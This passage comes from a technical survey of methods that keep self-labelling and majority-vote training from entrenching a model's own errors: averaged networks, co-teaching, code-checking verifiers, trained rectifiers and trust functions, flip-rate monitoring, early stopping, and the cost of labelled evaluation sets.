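Half of the rejections are justified in both columns, so the rejections alone would not reveal that the second checker lets 15 errors through and the first only four. Neither checker would raise accuracy by overruling the student every time they disagree, because the net-gain rule gives zero for two equally accurate models. Their rejections are more useful for deciding which self-labels to drop or which questions to send to an expert.

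### Averages, restarts and second networks

The early remedies come from image classification. In Mean Teacher, the method that Tarvainen and Valpola introduced in 2017, the self-labels come from a second network whose weights are a running average of the student's:

$$\theta'_k = \beta\,\theta'_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the student's weights at step $k$ and $\theta'_k$ is the average. Averaging dampens the student's mistakes only if they are brief. With $\beta = 0.99$, a change in the student's weights that lasts ten steps enters the average at about 10% strength, and one that lasts 300 steps enters at about 95%.

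Curriculum labelling, a method from 2020, trains a network in rounds. Each round restarts from the original weights and uses more of the network's self-labels than the last, with the most confident added first. Restarting erases what the network has memorized, but wrong self-labels from the previous round can remain in the training data. EleutherAI's relabelling experiment also restarted each round and brought no consistent improvement.

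Co-teaching, from 2018, trains two networks together. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. The networks start from different random weights, so they should make different early mistakes and filter out some of each other's. In DivideMix, from 2020, each network sorts the examples into probably correct and probably mislabelled ones for the other to use. The averaged predictions of both networks then replace the labels that look wrong.

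*Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these methods on CIFAR-100, using a pretrained network and four labelled images per class. Training on the labelled images alone gave 48.2% accuracy. The last column adds the paper's own method, described below.

| Method | Source of self-labels | Accuracy | With Debiased Self-Training |
|---|---|---|---|
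| FixMatch | the network itself | 53.1% | 70.4% |
| Noisy Student | the network from the previous round | 52.8% | 68.9% |
| Mean Teacher | a running average of the network | 56.0% | 62.7% |
| DivideMix | two networks | 55.8% | 69.1% |

The methods differ in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of where the self-labels come from. Still, none of the alternatives beat FixMatch by more than three points. In a more direct test, the researchers gave one network two output layers, or heads, and had each produce self-labels for the other. Accuracy rose only from 53.1% to 53.4%.

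Two heads on one network share nearly all their weights, so they are less independent than two separate networks. But two language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint may not be much more independent than the two heads. Their weights can diverge during fine-tuning, yet both start with the same errors from pretraining. Co-teaching relies on different random starting weights, which these models have only in their new classification heads.

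### Separating the two uses of a self-label

Debiased Self-Training also uses two heads, but they do different jobs. The main head produces the self-labels but trains only on correctly labelled images. A second head, used only during training, learns from the self-labels. A wrong self-label therefore never trains the head that produced it, but it can still affect that head indirectly, because the two heads share an underlying network that learns from both.

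The method also trains a deliberately bad third head, which must classify the labelled images correctly but disagree with the current self-labels on as many unlabelled images as it can. The underlying network then adjusts its features to make such disagreement harder, which moves images away from the boundary between classes.

| Version | Accuracy with supervised pretraining | Accuracy with unsupervised pretraining |
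|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 53.1% | 51.4% |
| Two heads labelling for each other | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| Separate linear head for self-labels | 58.2% | 59.0% |
| Separate nonlinear head for self-labels | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| Nonlinear head plus worst-case head | 70.4% | 68.2% |

Separating the heads helped far more than having them label for each other. The gain was largest on the classes that self-training had harmed most. Under FixMatch, accuracy rose from 60% to 80% on some classes but fell from 15% to zero on others, and the 20 worst classes averaged 1.0%. The separate head raised that average to 28.5%, and the worst-case head to 34.5%.

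The worst-case head contributed the largest single gain, but it has no independent information about the unlabelled images. If the network confidently puts a whole group of images in the wrong class, making every head agree on them will not correct the error. The correction in this method ultimately comes from the labelled images.

### Verifiers that learn from consensus

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent applications of some of these ideas to language models. Self-Harmony rewords each question and prefers answers that the model gives to both versions. CoVerRL trains a model to verify answers as well as generate them, but takes the training examples for verification from majority votes. Shen and colleagues object that a verifier trained this way can learn a wrong consensus and is then unlikely to reject it.

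The objection is sound, but these verifiers can still be useful. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that CoVerRL, tested on Llama-3.2-3B, averaged 27.6% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 24.1% for ordinary majority-vote training. Perhaps the verifier learns general signs of a bad solution from questions where the majority is right, and can apply them where the majority is wrong. This would help least with a mistake that the model makes consistently, because every example of it in the verifier's training data would carry the wrong label.

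### Checking answers by running code

A program that recomputes an answer can get a different result from the student's, however confident the student is. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) added such a check to majority-vote training in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rose sharply with difficulty across MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, the hardest of the three.

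The student writes 64 solutions to each problem. For each solution, a second language model writes a short Python program that recomputes the answer, preferably from the problem statement alone. This model is instructed not to assume that the solution is correct. An interpreter runs the program, and if the result matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as $\omega$ votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the self-label. A weight of $\omega = 5$ worked best for the student with the largest gain.

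This check makes many mistakes. Across three students, it approved 41% to 59% of the correct solutions and, judging from the reported accuracy and precision, roughly a fifth of the wrong ones. Fewer than 40% of the approved solutions were correct, because most of the solutions it checked were wrong.

Weighted voting can still work with a check this poor. If the check approves half of the correct solutions and a fifth of the wrong ones, then with $\omega = 5$ the average votes per solution are

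$$\text{correct: } 0.5\times 5 + 0.5\times 1 = 3, \qquad \text{wrong: } 0.2\times 5 + 0.8\times 1 = 1.8$$

On average, the correct answer wins if it has more than 60% as many solutions as the leading wrong one. In the earlier example, 40% of samples gave one wrong answer and 35% gave the correct one. The correct answer would now win by 105 votes to 72 per 100 samples. If 60% of samples gave the wrong answer and 20% gave the correct one, the wrong answer would still win by 108 to 60.

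This calculation assumes that the check is equally likely to approve any wrong answer. If the second model misreads the problem the same way the student does, its programs may confirm the popular wrong answer nearly every time. In the 40%-to-35% example, that answer would then receive almost 200 votes.

The table gives the accuracy of single solutions after training.

| Student | AIME 2024, votes only | AIME 2024, with code checks | MATH-500, votes only | MATH-500, with code checks |
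|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% | 20.8% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3% | 17.1% | 61.6% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4% | 40.0% | 88.4% | 89.5% |

Code checks did better in all 15 combinations of student and problem set, and each student gained 1.5 to 2.9 points on average. The largest gain on AIME was equivalent to one and a half of its 30 problems. The checks changed the winning answer for 12.9% of questions on MATH-500 but only 5.4% on AIME, so they probably left most wrong majorities on the hardest problems unchanged.

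Further tests help separate the effect of using another model from the effect of running code. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a separate model that judged solutions without running code raised AIME accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3%, and letting it run code raised accuracy to 20.8%. When the student wrote its own checking programs, it reached only 16.7%. But the other two students gained almost as much from their own checks as from a separate model's. Running a program can evidently expose a calculation error even when the same model wrote both the solution and the program.

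A very small verifier, with half a billion parameters, lowered average accuracy to 14.3%, from 15.7% with votes alone. Many of its programs did no calculation and simply printed the answer from the solution they were supposed to check. Accuracy also fell when Liao and colleagues let the student run code while solving problems, without a separate check. They attribute this decline to votes that rewarded errors in using the tool.

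The method also works on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Ordinary majority-vote training lowered a small model's accuracy on them from 52.1% to 48.6%, but checks by a program that solves logical constraints raised it to 78.5%. *JURY-RL* (2026) instead attempts a formal proof of the majority answer. A single attempt can fail even when the answer is correct, but several attempts succeed more often. Also checking the second and third most common answers did not improve final accuracy.

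### Correctors trained on labelled questions

When no program can check the answers, a model trained on other questions with known answers may be able to judge them. Shen and colleagues call theirs a rectifier. They collect a model's solutions to labelled questions and train the rectifier to score each one from 0 to 9. For a score $s$, the main part of its reward is

$$1 - 2\left(\frac{s}{9} - c\right)^2$$

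where $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A score of 9 therefore earns 1 if the solution is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Training gives extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers, the cases in which popularity is misleading.

The researchers then freeze the rectifier, so it can't adapt to the student's mistakes. During the student's training, it checks the most common answer and accepts it if the score is 5 or more. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common one. If it accepts neither, no solution to that question earns a reward.

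The table shows four of the nine combinations they tested. The last column is for students trained on the correct answers to the same questions.

| Student and task | Majority votes | With the rectifier | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 69.6% | 70.5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 20.2% | 24.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, hardest MATH questions | 79.8% | 80.7% | 83.8% |
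| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC 2023 | 49.5% | 60.2% | 88.2% |

The rectifier improved accuracy in all nine combinations, though most results come from a single run. The one combination run with three random seeds gained 3.3, 5.8 and 4.8 points. The rectifier in the bottom row had trained on 100 labelled questions from MATH and none from AMC, so what it learned transferred at least partly between the two. The researchers tested each student on the same questions it had trained on, so any memorized answers would inflate the last column in particular.

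In the first row, the rectifier removed wrong rewards much more often than it found right answers. When the team applied both labelling rules to the same 92,160 solutions, the number of wrong solutions that earned a reward fell from 4,012 to 1,081, while the number of correct solutions that earned none rose from 1,088 to 2,284. Counted by question, the rectifier replaced a wrong majority answer with the correct one 48 times and withheld the reward 357 times.

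Withholding a reward avoids reinforcing a wrong answer further, but it does not teach the student the right one. On one algebra problem, the student kept answering zero. The rectifier rejected that answer all eight times the problem came up, but the procedure never selected the correct answer, and the student was still giving no correct answers at the end. On another problem, the rectifier rejected one wrong answer and gave the top score to a different wrong answer.

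Shen and colleagues also tested rectifiers without the labelled training, which is relevant to the worry about using two copies of one model. When the student and rectifier both started as Qwen3-1.7B, the student reached 19.0% on AIME 2024 with the untrained rectifier, below the 20.2% it reached with majority votes alone. Training the rectifier on labelled questions raised the result to 21.5%. Each difference is less than one problem out of 30, so these results are only suggestive. The effect of training was clearer in a larger comparison on fixed solutions, where a 4-billion-parameter rectifier accepted 52% of wrong solutions before training and 18% after, while the share of correct solutions it failed to accept rose from 5% to 10%.

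#### Learning when to believe the supervisor

Uzunoğlu and colleagues train their trust function, the filter based on the supervisor's activations, to judge the weak labels instead of the student's answers. Filtering the weak labels protects the student from supervisor errors without using self-labels. The labels that remain are more likely to be right when they contradict the student.

Their clearest test used Gemma3-1B to supervise Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. The student began at 45.8%. Training on randomly chosen weak labels lowered this to 43.0%, and training on the labels the supervisor gave the highest probability lowered it to 41.3%. Training on labels the trust function selected raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% reached with correct labels.

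The trust function needs a fair amount of labelled data. On chess puzzles, its ROC AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. A function trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions scored 0.556, barely better than chance (0.5).

A small labelled sample from the target task can help to choose the cut-off. If a fraction $\hat r$ of the $n$ sampled labels above a given cut-off are wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate above it is at most

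$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 95% confidence that no more than 10% of the selected labels are wrong, the sample must contain at least 150 labels above the cut-off, even if all are correct. If it contains 300, at most eight can be wrong. The bound applies to a cut-off fixed in advance, so trying many cut-offs on one sample weakens the guarantee.

### Long training with an imperfect verifier

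A verifier with beliefs of its own can eventually pass its mistakes on to the student. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse this for linear regression. In each round, a model generates data, a verifier discards examples too far from what it expects, and a new model trains on the rest. If $\theta_c$ is the centre of the verifier's beliefs, it accepts an example $(x, y)$ when

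$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

The radius $r$ sets how strict the verifier is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for ordinary noise. Filtering makes the model's estimate less variable, which can reduce its error at first. But the estimate eventually converges to $\theta_c$, whether or not $\theta_c$ is the true value. Stricter filtering changes how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to.

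A simplified example with one number shows how early gains can reverse. Suppose the true value is 10, the model starts at 8, the verifier's estimates centre on 11, and each round moves the model halfway towards 11.

| Round | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 9.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 0.63 |
| Eventually | 11.00 | 1.00 |

The final model is better than the first, but worse than the model after round one or two. If the model had started at 10.3, every round would have increased its error, but if it had started at 14, its error would have fallen steadily and levelled off at 1.

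Yi and colleagues report that experiments with image generators and a small language model support the theory. In one experiment, a generator that had learned from 500 images of handwritten digits produced much clearer digits after 40 rounds of filtering with a verifier, but its output degraded severely without the verifier.

The theorem does not cover classifiers that train on a fixed set of questions, but the same risk exists wherever a frozen verifier controls which answers earn a reward. If the verifier always mistakes one kind of wrong answer for a correct one, further training makes that answer more common. The verifier's approval rate will keep rising, so a team has to judge progress on labelled questions that the verifier does not score.

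### When no one can check the answers

The table lists what each remedy requires and whether it would be available for the tasks that weak-to-strong training is meant to model.

| Remedy | What it requires | Available if no one can check the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged copy or restarts | only the student | yes, but lasting mistakes survive |
| Co-teaching or DivideMix | a second network | yes, but shared mistakes survive |
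| Verifier trained on majority votes | only the student's samples | yes, but it can learn the student's mistakes |
| Debiased Self-Training | some correct labels for the task | no |
| Code, logic or proof checks | answers that a program can test | no, except for parts of an answer |
| Frozen rectifier | correct labels for related questions | yes, if its judgement transfers |
| Trust function | correct labels in the same format, and the supervisor's activations | yes, if it transfers and the supervisor is a model |

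A team could adapt Debiased Self-Training by training the main head on weak labels and the second head on the student's own labels. The student's errors would then no longer directly oppose correct weak labels. But the main head would learn the supervisor's errors with nothing to counter them, which is the problem the auxiliary confidence loss was meant to solve.

Another limitation of trust functions is that they need the weak supervisor's activations, which aren't available if the supervisor is a person. A rectifier takes only the question and the written solution as input, so it could in principle evaluate a person's answers too. In a yes-or-no task, it could also set the self-label weight $\alpha$ separately for each question, using a high value where it accepts the student's answer and zero where it doesn't. Lang and colleagues' selective method is similar, except that its classifier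 is part of the student.

Both kinds of trained corrector depend on transfer from questions that people can answer to ones they can't. Uzunoğlu and colleagues provide some evidence on this by training a trust function on MATH and applying it to much harder olympiad problems. Only 69% of the labels it selected were correct, compared with 98% on general-knowledge questions. Students trained on the selected olympiad labels still improved 89% to 93% as much as students trained on correct labels. But students trained on randomly chosen labels improved 73% to 85% as much, so much of the improvement did not depend on the selection.

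Before relying on a corrector, a team can run a similar test by training the corrector on the easier two thirds of its labelled questions and measuring how many of the student's confident errors the corrector catches on the hardest third. If the corrector catches 80% of these errors on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, it will probably catch an even smaller share on questions that are too hard to label.

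## Noticing entrenched errors while training runs

Mistakes that a corrector misses stay in the training targets, so a team also needs to notice them during the run. Average accuracy is a poor guide because it shows only the net effect of gains and losses.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, by Lin, Kuai and colleagues, tracks each problem separately through majority-vote training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on four math problem sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500), with 64 sampled solutions per vote. For each problem, they compared the share of correct solutions at the first three checkpoints with the share at the last five.

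### What happened to individual problems

On AIME 2025 and MATH-500 combined, the models were reliably right throughout training on 44.5% of problems, got worse on 21.6% and learned to solve 0.7%. The three models differed greatly on MATH-500.

| Model | Right throughout | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

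Qwen3-4B already solved most of the problems, so its votes mainly reinforced correct answers. Llama's 269 degraded problems on MATH-500 make up nearly four fifths of the degraded cases in the pooled figure, so that figure is a poor guide to a typical model.

Lin and colleagues emphasize that degraded problems outnumber learned ones by 31 to 1, but their definitions account for some of this gap. A problem counts as learned only if the model starts below 15% and ends at 50% or more, so a rise from 20% to 95% doesn't qualify. A fall from 100% to 55% counts as degraded, even though the correct answer is still the majority answer.

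A bigger problem with the paper's claim that average accuracy hid the damage is that its category results conflict with its reported gains. Llama's reported accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, and Qwen2.5's rose from 77.2% to 81.0%. But overall accuracy is the average of the per-problem accuracies, so large losses on many problems must lower it unless other problems improve enough to offset them, and few improved. Weighting each category's average change by its size gives an overall fall of about 36 points for Llama and 9 for Qwen2.5.

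The paper does not reconcile these figures. The reported accuracies may come from the best point in each run and the problem categories from the end. For Llama on AMC, the paper describes an irreversible drop in test accuracy, but its results table shows a gain from 20.6% to 31.3%. The per-problem records are still good evidence that correct answers can disappear during training, but the exact shares are less certain.

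Average reward accuracy, the share of solutions that receive the correct reward, can also mislead. Shen and colleagues measured it while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on majority votes. It stayed around 94%, but by the end 82% of the remaining errors were rewards for wrong solutions. Suppose a wrong answer becomes the self-label with 6 of 32 votes, the correct answer has 4, and the other 22 solutions give various other wrong answers. Those 22 correctly receive no reward, so reward accuracy is 69% even though the self-label is wrong. In a yes-or-no task there are no other wrong answers, so a wrong self-label makes every reward wrong.

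### While the correct answer can still win

The records suggest that many correct answers persist for a while before training suppresses them. Lin and colleagues examined problems that degraded during training or were wrong throughout. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answers to these problems received about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the final third. They call the early period the "correct-answer extinction window". It lasted for roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME problems.

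Two measurements describe what is happening to a problem during this period, and neither needs a correct label. The match rate is the share of samples that give the most common answer. The flip rate is how often that answer has changed recently. For problem $i$ at step $t$, let $n_i^t$ be the number of samples, out of $K$, that give the most common answer. Let $c_i^t$ be 1 if that answer differs from the one at the previous step, and 0 if it doesn't. With a window of $W$ steps,

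$$\text{match rate} = \frac{n_i^t}{K}, \qquad \text{flip rate (FR)} = \frac{c_i^{t} + c_i^{t-1} + \dots + c_i^{t-W+1}}{W}$$

Lin and colleagues set $W$ to 5. In their introduction they also use "match rate" for the share of problems whose majority answer is correct, which does require labels.

Here is an invented example with 64 samples per vote. The correct answer is 12, and the main competitor is 15.

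| Step | Votes for 12 | Votes for 15 | Majority answer | Changed | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 20 | 12 | | 0.38 |
| 1 | 23 | 26 | 15 | yes | 0.41 |
| 2 | 25 | 24 | 12 | yes | 0.39 |
| 3 | 21 | 28 | 15 | yes | 0.44 |
| 4 | 15 | 36 | 15 | no | 0.56 |
| 5 | 8 | 45 | 15 | no | 0.70 |

The majority answer changed at three of the last five steps, so the flip rate at step 5 is 0.6. If 15 stays the majority answer, the flip rate falls to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0 at step 8, five steps after the last change. By then the correct answer may have almost no votes left, so the fall itself, or the individual changes, would give an earlier warning than a flip rate of zero.

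Lin and colleagues found that the flip rate typically peaked and fell before test accuracy visibly declined. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it collapsed. But a falling flip rate only means that the answers are settling, and it falls in the same way when they settle on the correct one.

### Intervening before the answers settle

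TTRL-Guard, the method that Lin and colleagues built on these measurements, changes majority-vote training in three ways.

The first is to reduce the reward while an answer is unstable. The reward is multiplied by $1 - 0.5\,\text{FR}$, where FR is the flip rate, and reduced by a further 30% if the flip rate is above 0.3 and the match rate is above 0.6. At step 5 of the example, the reward for answering 15 is multiplied by $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. By step 8 the answer has stopped changing, so the reward is back at full strength.

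The method also gives a small reward to minority answers that make up at least a quarter of the samples, as long as the flip rate is above 0.3. In the example, the answer 12 qualifies at step 3 with 21 votes but not at step 4 with 15. A popular wrong answer can qualify too, and giving minority answers more weight than the default lowered accuracy in one test.

Finally, training skips most updates on problems that were once contested and now have an average match rate above 0.5 over the window. If the wrong answer, 15, gains more votes at step 6, the problem meets this condition, and training skips each later update with a 70% chance. This slows the reinforcement of 15 but doesn't bring the correct answer back. It also slows training on problems where the correct answer won a close contest.

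The table gives accuracy averaged over the four problem sets. SCOPE is a rival method that weights votes by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps, and CoVerRL is the method that trains a verifier on majority votes.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3% | 36.3% | 19.3% |
| Majority votes | 24.1% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
| Reduced rewards only | 27.1% | 44.6% | 58.6% |
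| Minority rewards only | 27.6% | 44.1% | 59.5% |
| Skipped updates only | 26.8% | 43.6% | 59.0% |
| All three (TTRL-Guard) | 29.2% | 45.5% | 59.7% |
| CoVerRL | 27.6% | 43.3% | 58.0% |
| SCOPE | 29.6% | 42.0% | 59.5% |

Each change helped on its own, and the combination was best for both Qwen models. SCOPE did slightly better on average for Llama and clearly better on MATH-500, with 61.7% against 57.3%. CoVerRL was ahead on AMC for Qwen2.5 and on AIME 2024 for Qwen3. About two thirds of TTRL-Guard's average gain over majority votes for Qwen2.5 came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, or between two and three more of the 30 problems.

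The effect was larger when milder declines were also counted. The share of MATH-500 problems that degraded fell from 60.2% to 28.0% for Llama and from 15.8% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5. The share that the models learned stayed at 1% or less, so the method mostly preserved what they could already do.

Lin and colleagues warn that settings chosen for one dataset can do harm on another, and accuracy for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 varied by 2.5 points as the flip-rate threshold went from 0.1 to 0.5. They recommend the method for models that start at roughly 30% to 70% accuracy. A team without labels can compute the flip rate but would have to guess the threshold or borrow one from a similar task.

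### Answers that never change

If every sample for a problem gives the same answer from the start, the problem has a flip rate of 0 and a match rate of 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues note that further sampling does not distinguish the two cases.

TTRL-Guard includes a rule for such problems. If the majority answer has never been contested and has a high match rate, the method reduces its reward by 15% for a few steps. The rule applies equally to correct answers, so it acts as a mild penalty on unanimity in general. As one would expect, the share of MATH-500 problems that stayed wrong from beginning to end changed little, going from 36.4% to 35.2% for Llama and from 20.2% to 22.0% for Qwen2.5.

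Other label-free curves help detect some failures. He et al. found that rewarding a model for the total probability of its solution led to ever shorter solutions, and that rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text. A plot of average length or a look at a few samples would reveal either problem. Majority-vote training degraded more gradually and had no such obvious symptom, while the reward the model assigned itself kept rising.

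#### Many questions drifting to one answer

Measurements on single problems also don't show whether different problems are moving towards the same answer. Ding (2026) argues in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that this convergence is how majority-vote training collapses on large datasets. In the model Ding analyses, each yes-or-no problem has some weights of its own and one weight shared with all the others. The shared weight could represent a general preference for "yes". Every problem contributes to it at each step, whereas a problem's own weights receive only a small part of the training signal.

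A slight imbalance in the shared weight grows while the model is still uncertain about the problems. With three samples per vote, this lasts as long as the model gives its preferred answer a probability below about 79%. The imbalance shrinks once the model has become confident. A larger dataset slows the model's progress on each problem, which gives the shared preference more time to grow. This would explain why He and colleagues' runs collapsed on 512 problems but not on 32. Ding confirmed the main predictions in simulations. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, but estimates made before training were poor predictors of which runs would collapse.

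Recording how answers are distributed across questions can help reveal entrenched errors during training. With the auxiliary confidence loss, the self-labels hide a drift toward one answer, because the moving threshold makes half of each batch "yes" whatever the student predicts. The share of predictions above 0.5 would show the drift. However, an even split between answers doesn't rule out entrenched errors. When Ding added a bonus for keeping the answers evenly spread, the Transformer drifted in another shared direction and still lost accuracy. In a language task, that might mean answering "yes" to all long questions and "no" to all short ones.

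### A log for the confidence loss

Lin and colleagues' measurements come from majority-vote training on written answers. The proposal below adapts them to a student trained with the auxiliary confidence loss, and would need testing.

The team can pick a fixed set of training questions and record the student's predictions on them at regular intervals. A flip rate over five training visits won't work, because a typical student sees each example only twice. With 400 questions and 20 checks, the student makes 8,000 extra predictions. A training step takes roughly three times the computation of a prediction, so training on 10,000 examples twice takes about as much computation as 60,000 predictions, and the checks add about 13%.

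For each question, the log should contain the student's probability, its self-label, the weak label, whether the two labels disagree, and the last check at which the student's answer changed. The answer should be defined by whether the probability is above 0.5, and the self-label should be recorded separately because the batch threshold can make it differ from the answer. The entries below are invented for an example run in which $\alpha$ rises to 0.5 over the first 20% of training.

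| Question | Weak label | Student at 5% of run | At 10% | At 20% | At 40% | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.06 | by 10% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.55 | by 20% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 | none |
| D | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | none |

Question A needs no attention unless the supervisor is wrong. B and C should go to a reviewer first, since the student has settled on an answer that contradicts a confident weak label. On B, something the student learned from other questions pushed its prediction above 0.5 just as the self-label became strong enough to keep it there. The student's answer to C may reflect real knowledge from pretraining or a false belief. D looks perfect in the log, but if the correct answer is "no", the student and supervisor share an error that can't be detected from the log.

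The weak label gives this log an advantage over one for majority-vote training. In a yes-or-no task, the student disagrees with the supervisor on every error that is the student's own, even if the student never changed its answer. In the earlier count of 1,000 questions, the two models disagreed on 300, including 100 where the error was the student's own. They agreed on the other 700, including 100 where they shared an error. A reviewer would find a student mistake in one of every three disagreements and one of every seven agreements.

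Two measures are worth plotting: the share of answers that changed since the last check, and the number of disagreements that have stayed the same for several checks. Answers also settle because the learning rate is falling, so the plots need a comparison. The team can save the student shortly before $\alpha$ starts to matter and continue training a second copy on weak labels alone. If answers in the main run stop changing soon after $\alpha$ passes 0.4 while those in the second copy keep changing, the self-labels are probably keeping the main run's answers fixed. The reviewer still has to check whether more of those fixed answers are right than wrong.

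When the review finds a cluster of the student's own errors, returning to an earlier checkpoint is probably better than adjusting the settings and continuing. In an experiment from *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter and trained on majority votes, with a bonus for exploration. In one version, a model that had already collapsed needed a stronger bonus to recover than a fresh model needed to avoid collapsing. The same is true in the one-question calculation. With a weak label of 0.1, the student keeps a correct "no" at an $\alpha$ of 0.5, but once it has switched to "yes", $\alpha$ must drop below 0.44 before the weak label can bring it back.

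### Deciding when to stop

Stopping early is the simplest response to a run that is getting worse, but it is hard to know when to stop. Burns and colleagues measured gains from early stopping of about 15 points of PGR with ordinary training and 5 with the confidence loss, but they used true labels to choose the stopping point. They describe this as "cheating" because the setting they study has no true labels.

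The benefit also varied by task. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, using true labels to decide when to stop typically added only about 5 points with ordinary training. Burns and colleagues add that their best accuracies may be slightly too high, since they picked the highest of many noisy measurements. A team with 300 labelled questions would have the same problem. At 80% accuracy, each measurement has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the best of 20 independent measurements would be about four points too high. Measurements from successive checkpoints are far from independent, so the real error would be smaller.

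Theory offers some support for stopping early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a setting with abundant data in which a student stopped at the right time fits every correct weak label and none of the wrong ones. It also finds that, with less data, a student that fits all its weak labels can do well or badly on new questions, so early stopping isn't always necessary. In simulations for *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), long training led well-pretrained students to learn the supervisor's systematic errors. Poorly pretrained students never beat their supervisors, so no stopping point would have helped.

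Early stopping mainly protects a student from its supervisor's errors. A false belief from pretraining is present from the start, and stopping sooner gives correct weak labels less time to remove it. In the earlier hypothetical run trained only on weak labels, the student's own errors fell from 8% at the most accurate checkpoint to 4% at the end. A team mainly worried about such errors should therefore compare checkpoints by type of error as well as by accuracy.

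### What a trusted set costs

Only correct labels can expose a confident error that never changes and that the supervisor shares. The number needed depends on how small a decline the team wants to detect. Sumit and colleagues saw accuracy among their model's most confident fifth of answers fall from 86.7% to 80.0%, which is a reasonable size of problem to plan for. Suppose the team compares two independent samples of such answers, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Each sample then needs

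$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.867\,(1-0.867) + 0.80\,(1-0.80)\big]}{(0.867-0.80)^2} \approx 480$$

answers. Since only a fifth of questions belong to the confident group, that means labelling about 2,400 randomly chosen questions per measurement. If an expert needs five minutes for each, the work takes 200 hours. Sumit and colleagues had 120 answers in the group. A single comparison between independent samples of that size would detect the fall less than 30% of the time, although their three training runs make the finding firmer than this suggests.

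Checking more often requires a larger sample for each measurement. With five planned comparisons, keeping the overall risk of a false alarm near 5% means testing each at the 1% level, which requires about 720 confident answers per measurement.

The team can cut the labelling from 200 hours to 40 by running the student on unlabelled questions first and labelling only those it answers confidently. The team will need more labels later, as the student becomes confident in other answers.

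Using the same questions at every check also helps, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. Suppose 8.7% of the answers in a fixed group go from right to wrong between two checks and 2.0% go from wrong to right. The net fall is again 6.7 points, but about 185 questions are enough to detect it. A fixed group doesn't include answers the student becomes confident in later, so the team should add a few of those at each check.

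Labelling disagreements takes even less expert time and bears more directly on whether to keep using self-labels. By the net-gain rule, the student's answers are worth keeping only if it is right in more than half of its disagreements with the supervisor. An expert can label 70 randomly chosen disagreements in about six hours, and about that many are enough to distinguish a student that is right in two thirds of them from one that is right in half, with the same error rates as before. If the student is right in fewer than half, the team should lower $\alpha$ or return to an earlier checkpoint.

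A sample of disagreements contains no shared errors, so some of the budget should go to questions on which both models confidently agree. If 10% of these answers are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one mistake. One mistake doesn't establish a pattern, but the reviewer can use it to choose similar questions to label next.
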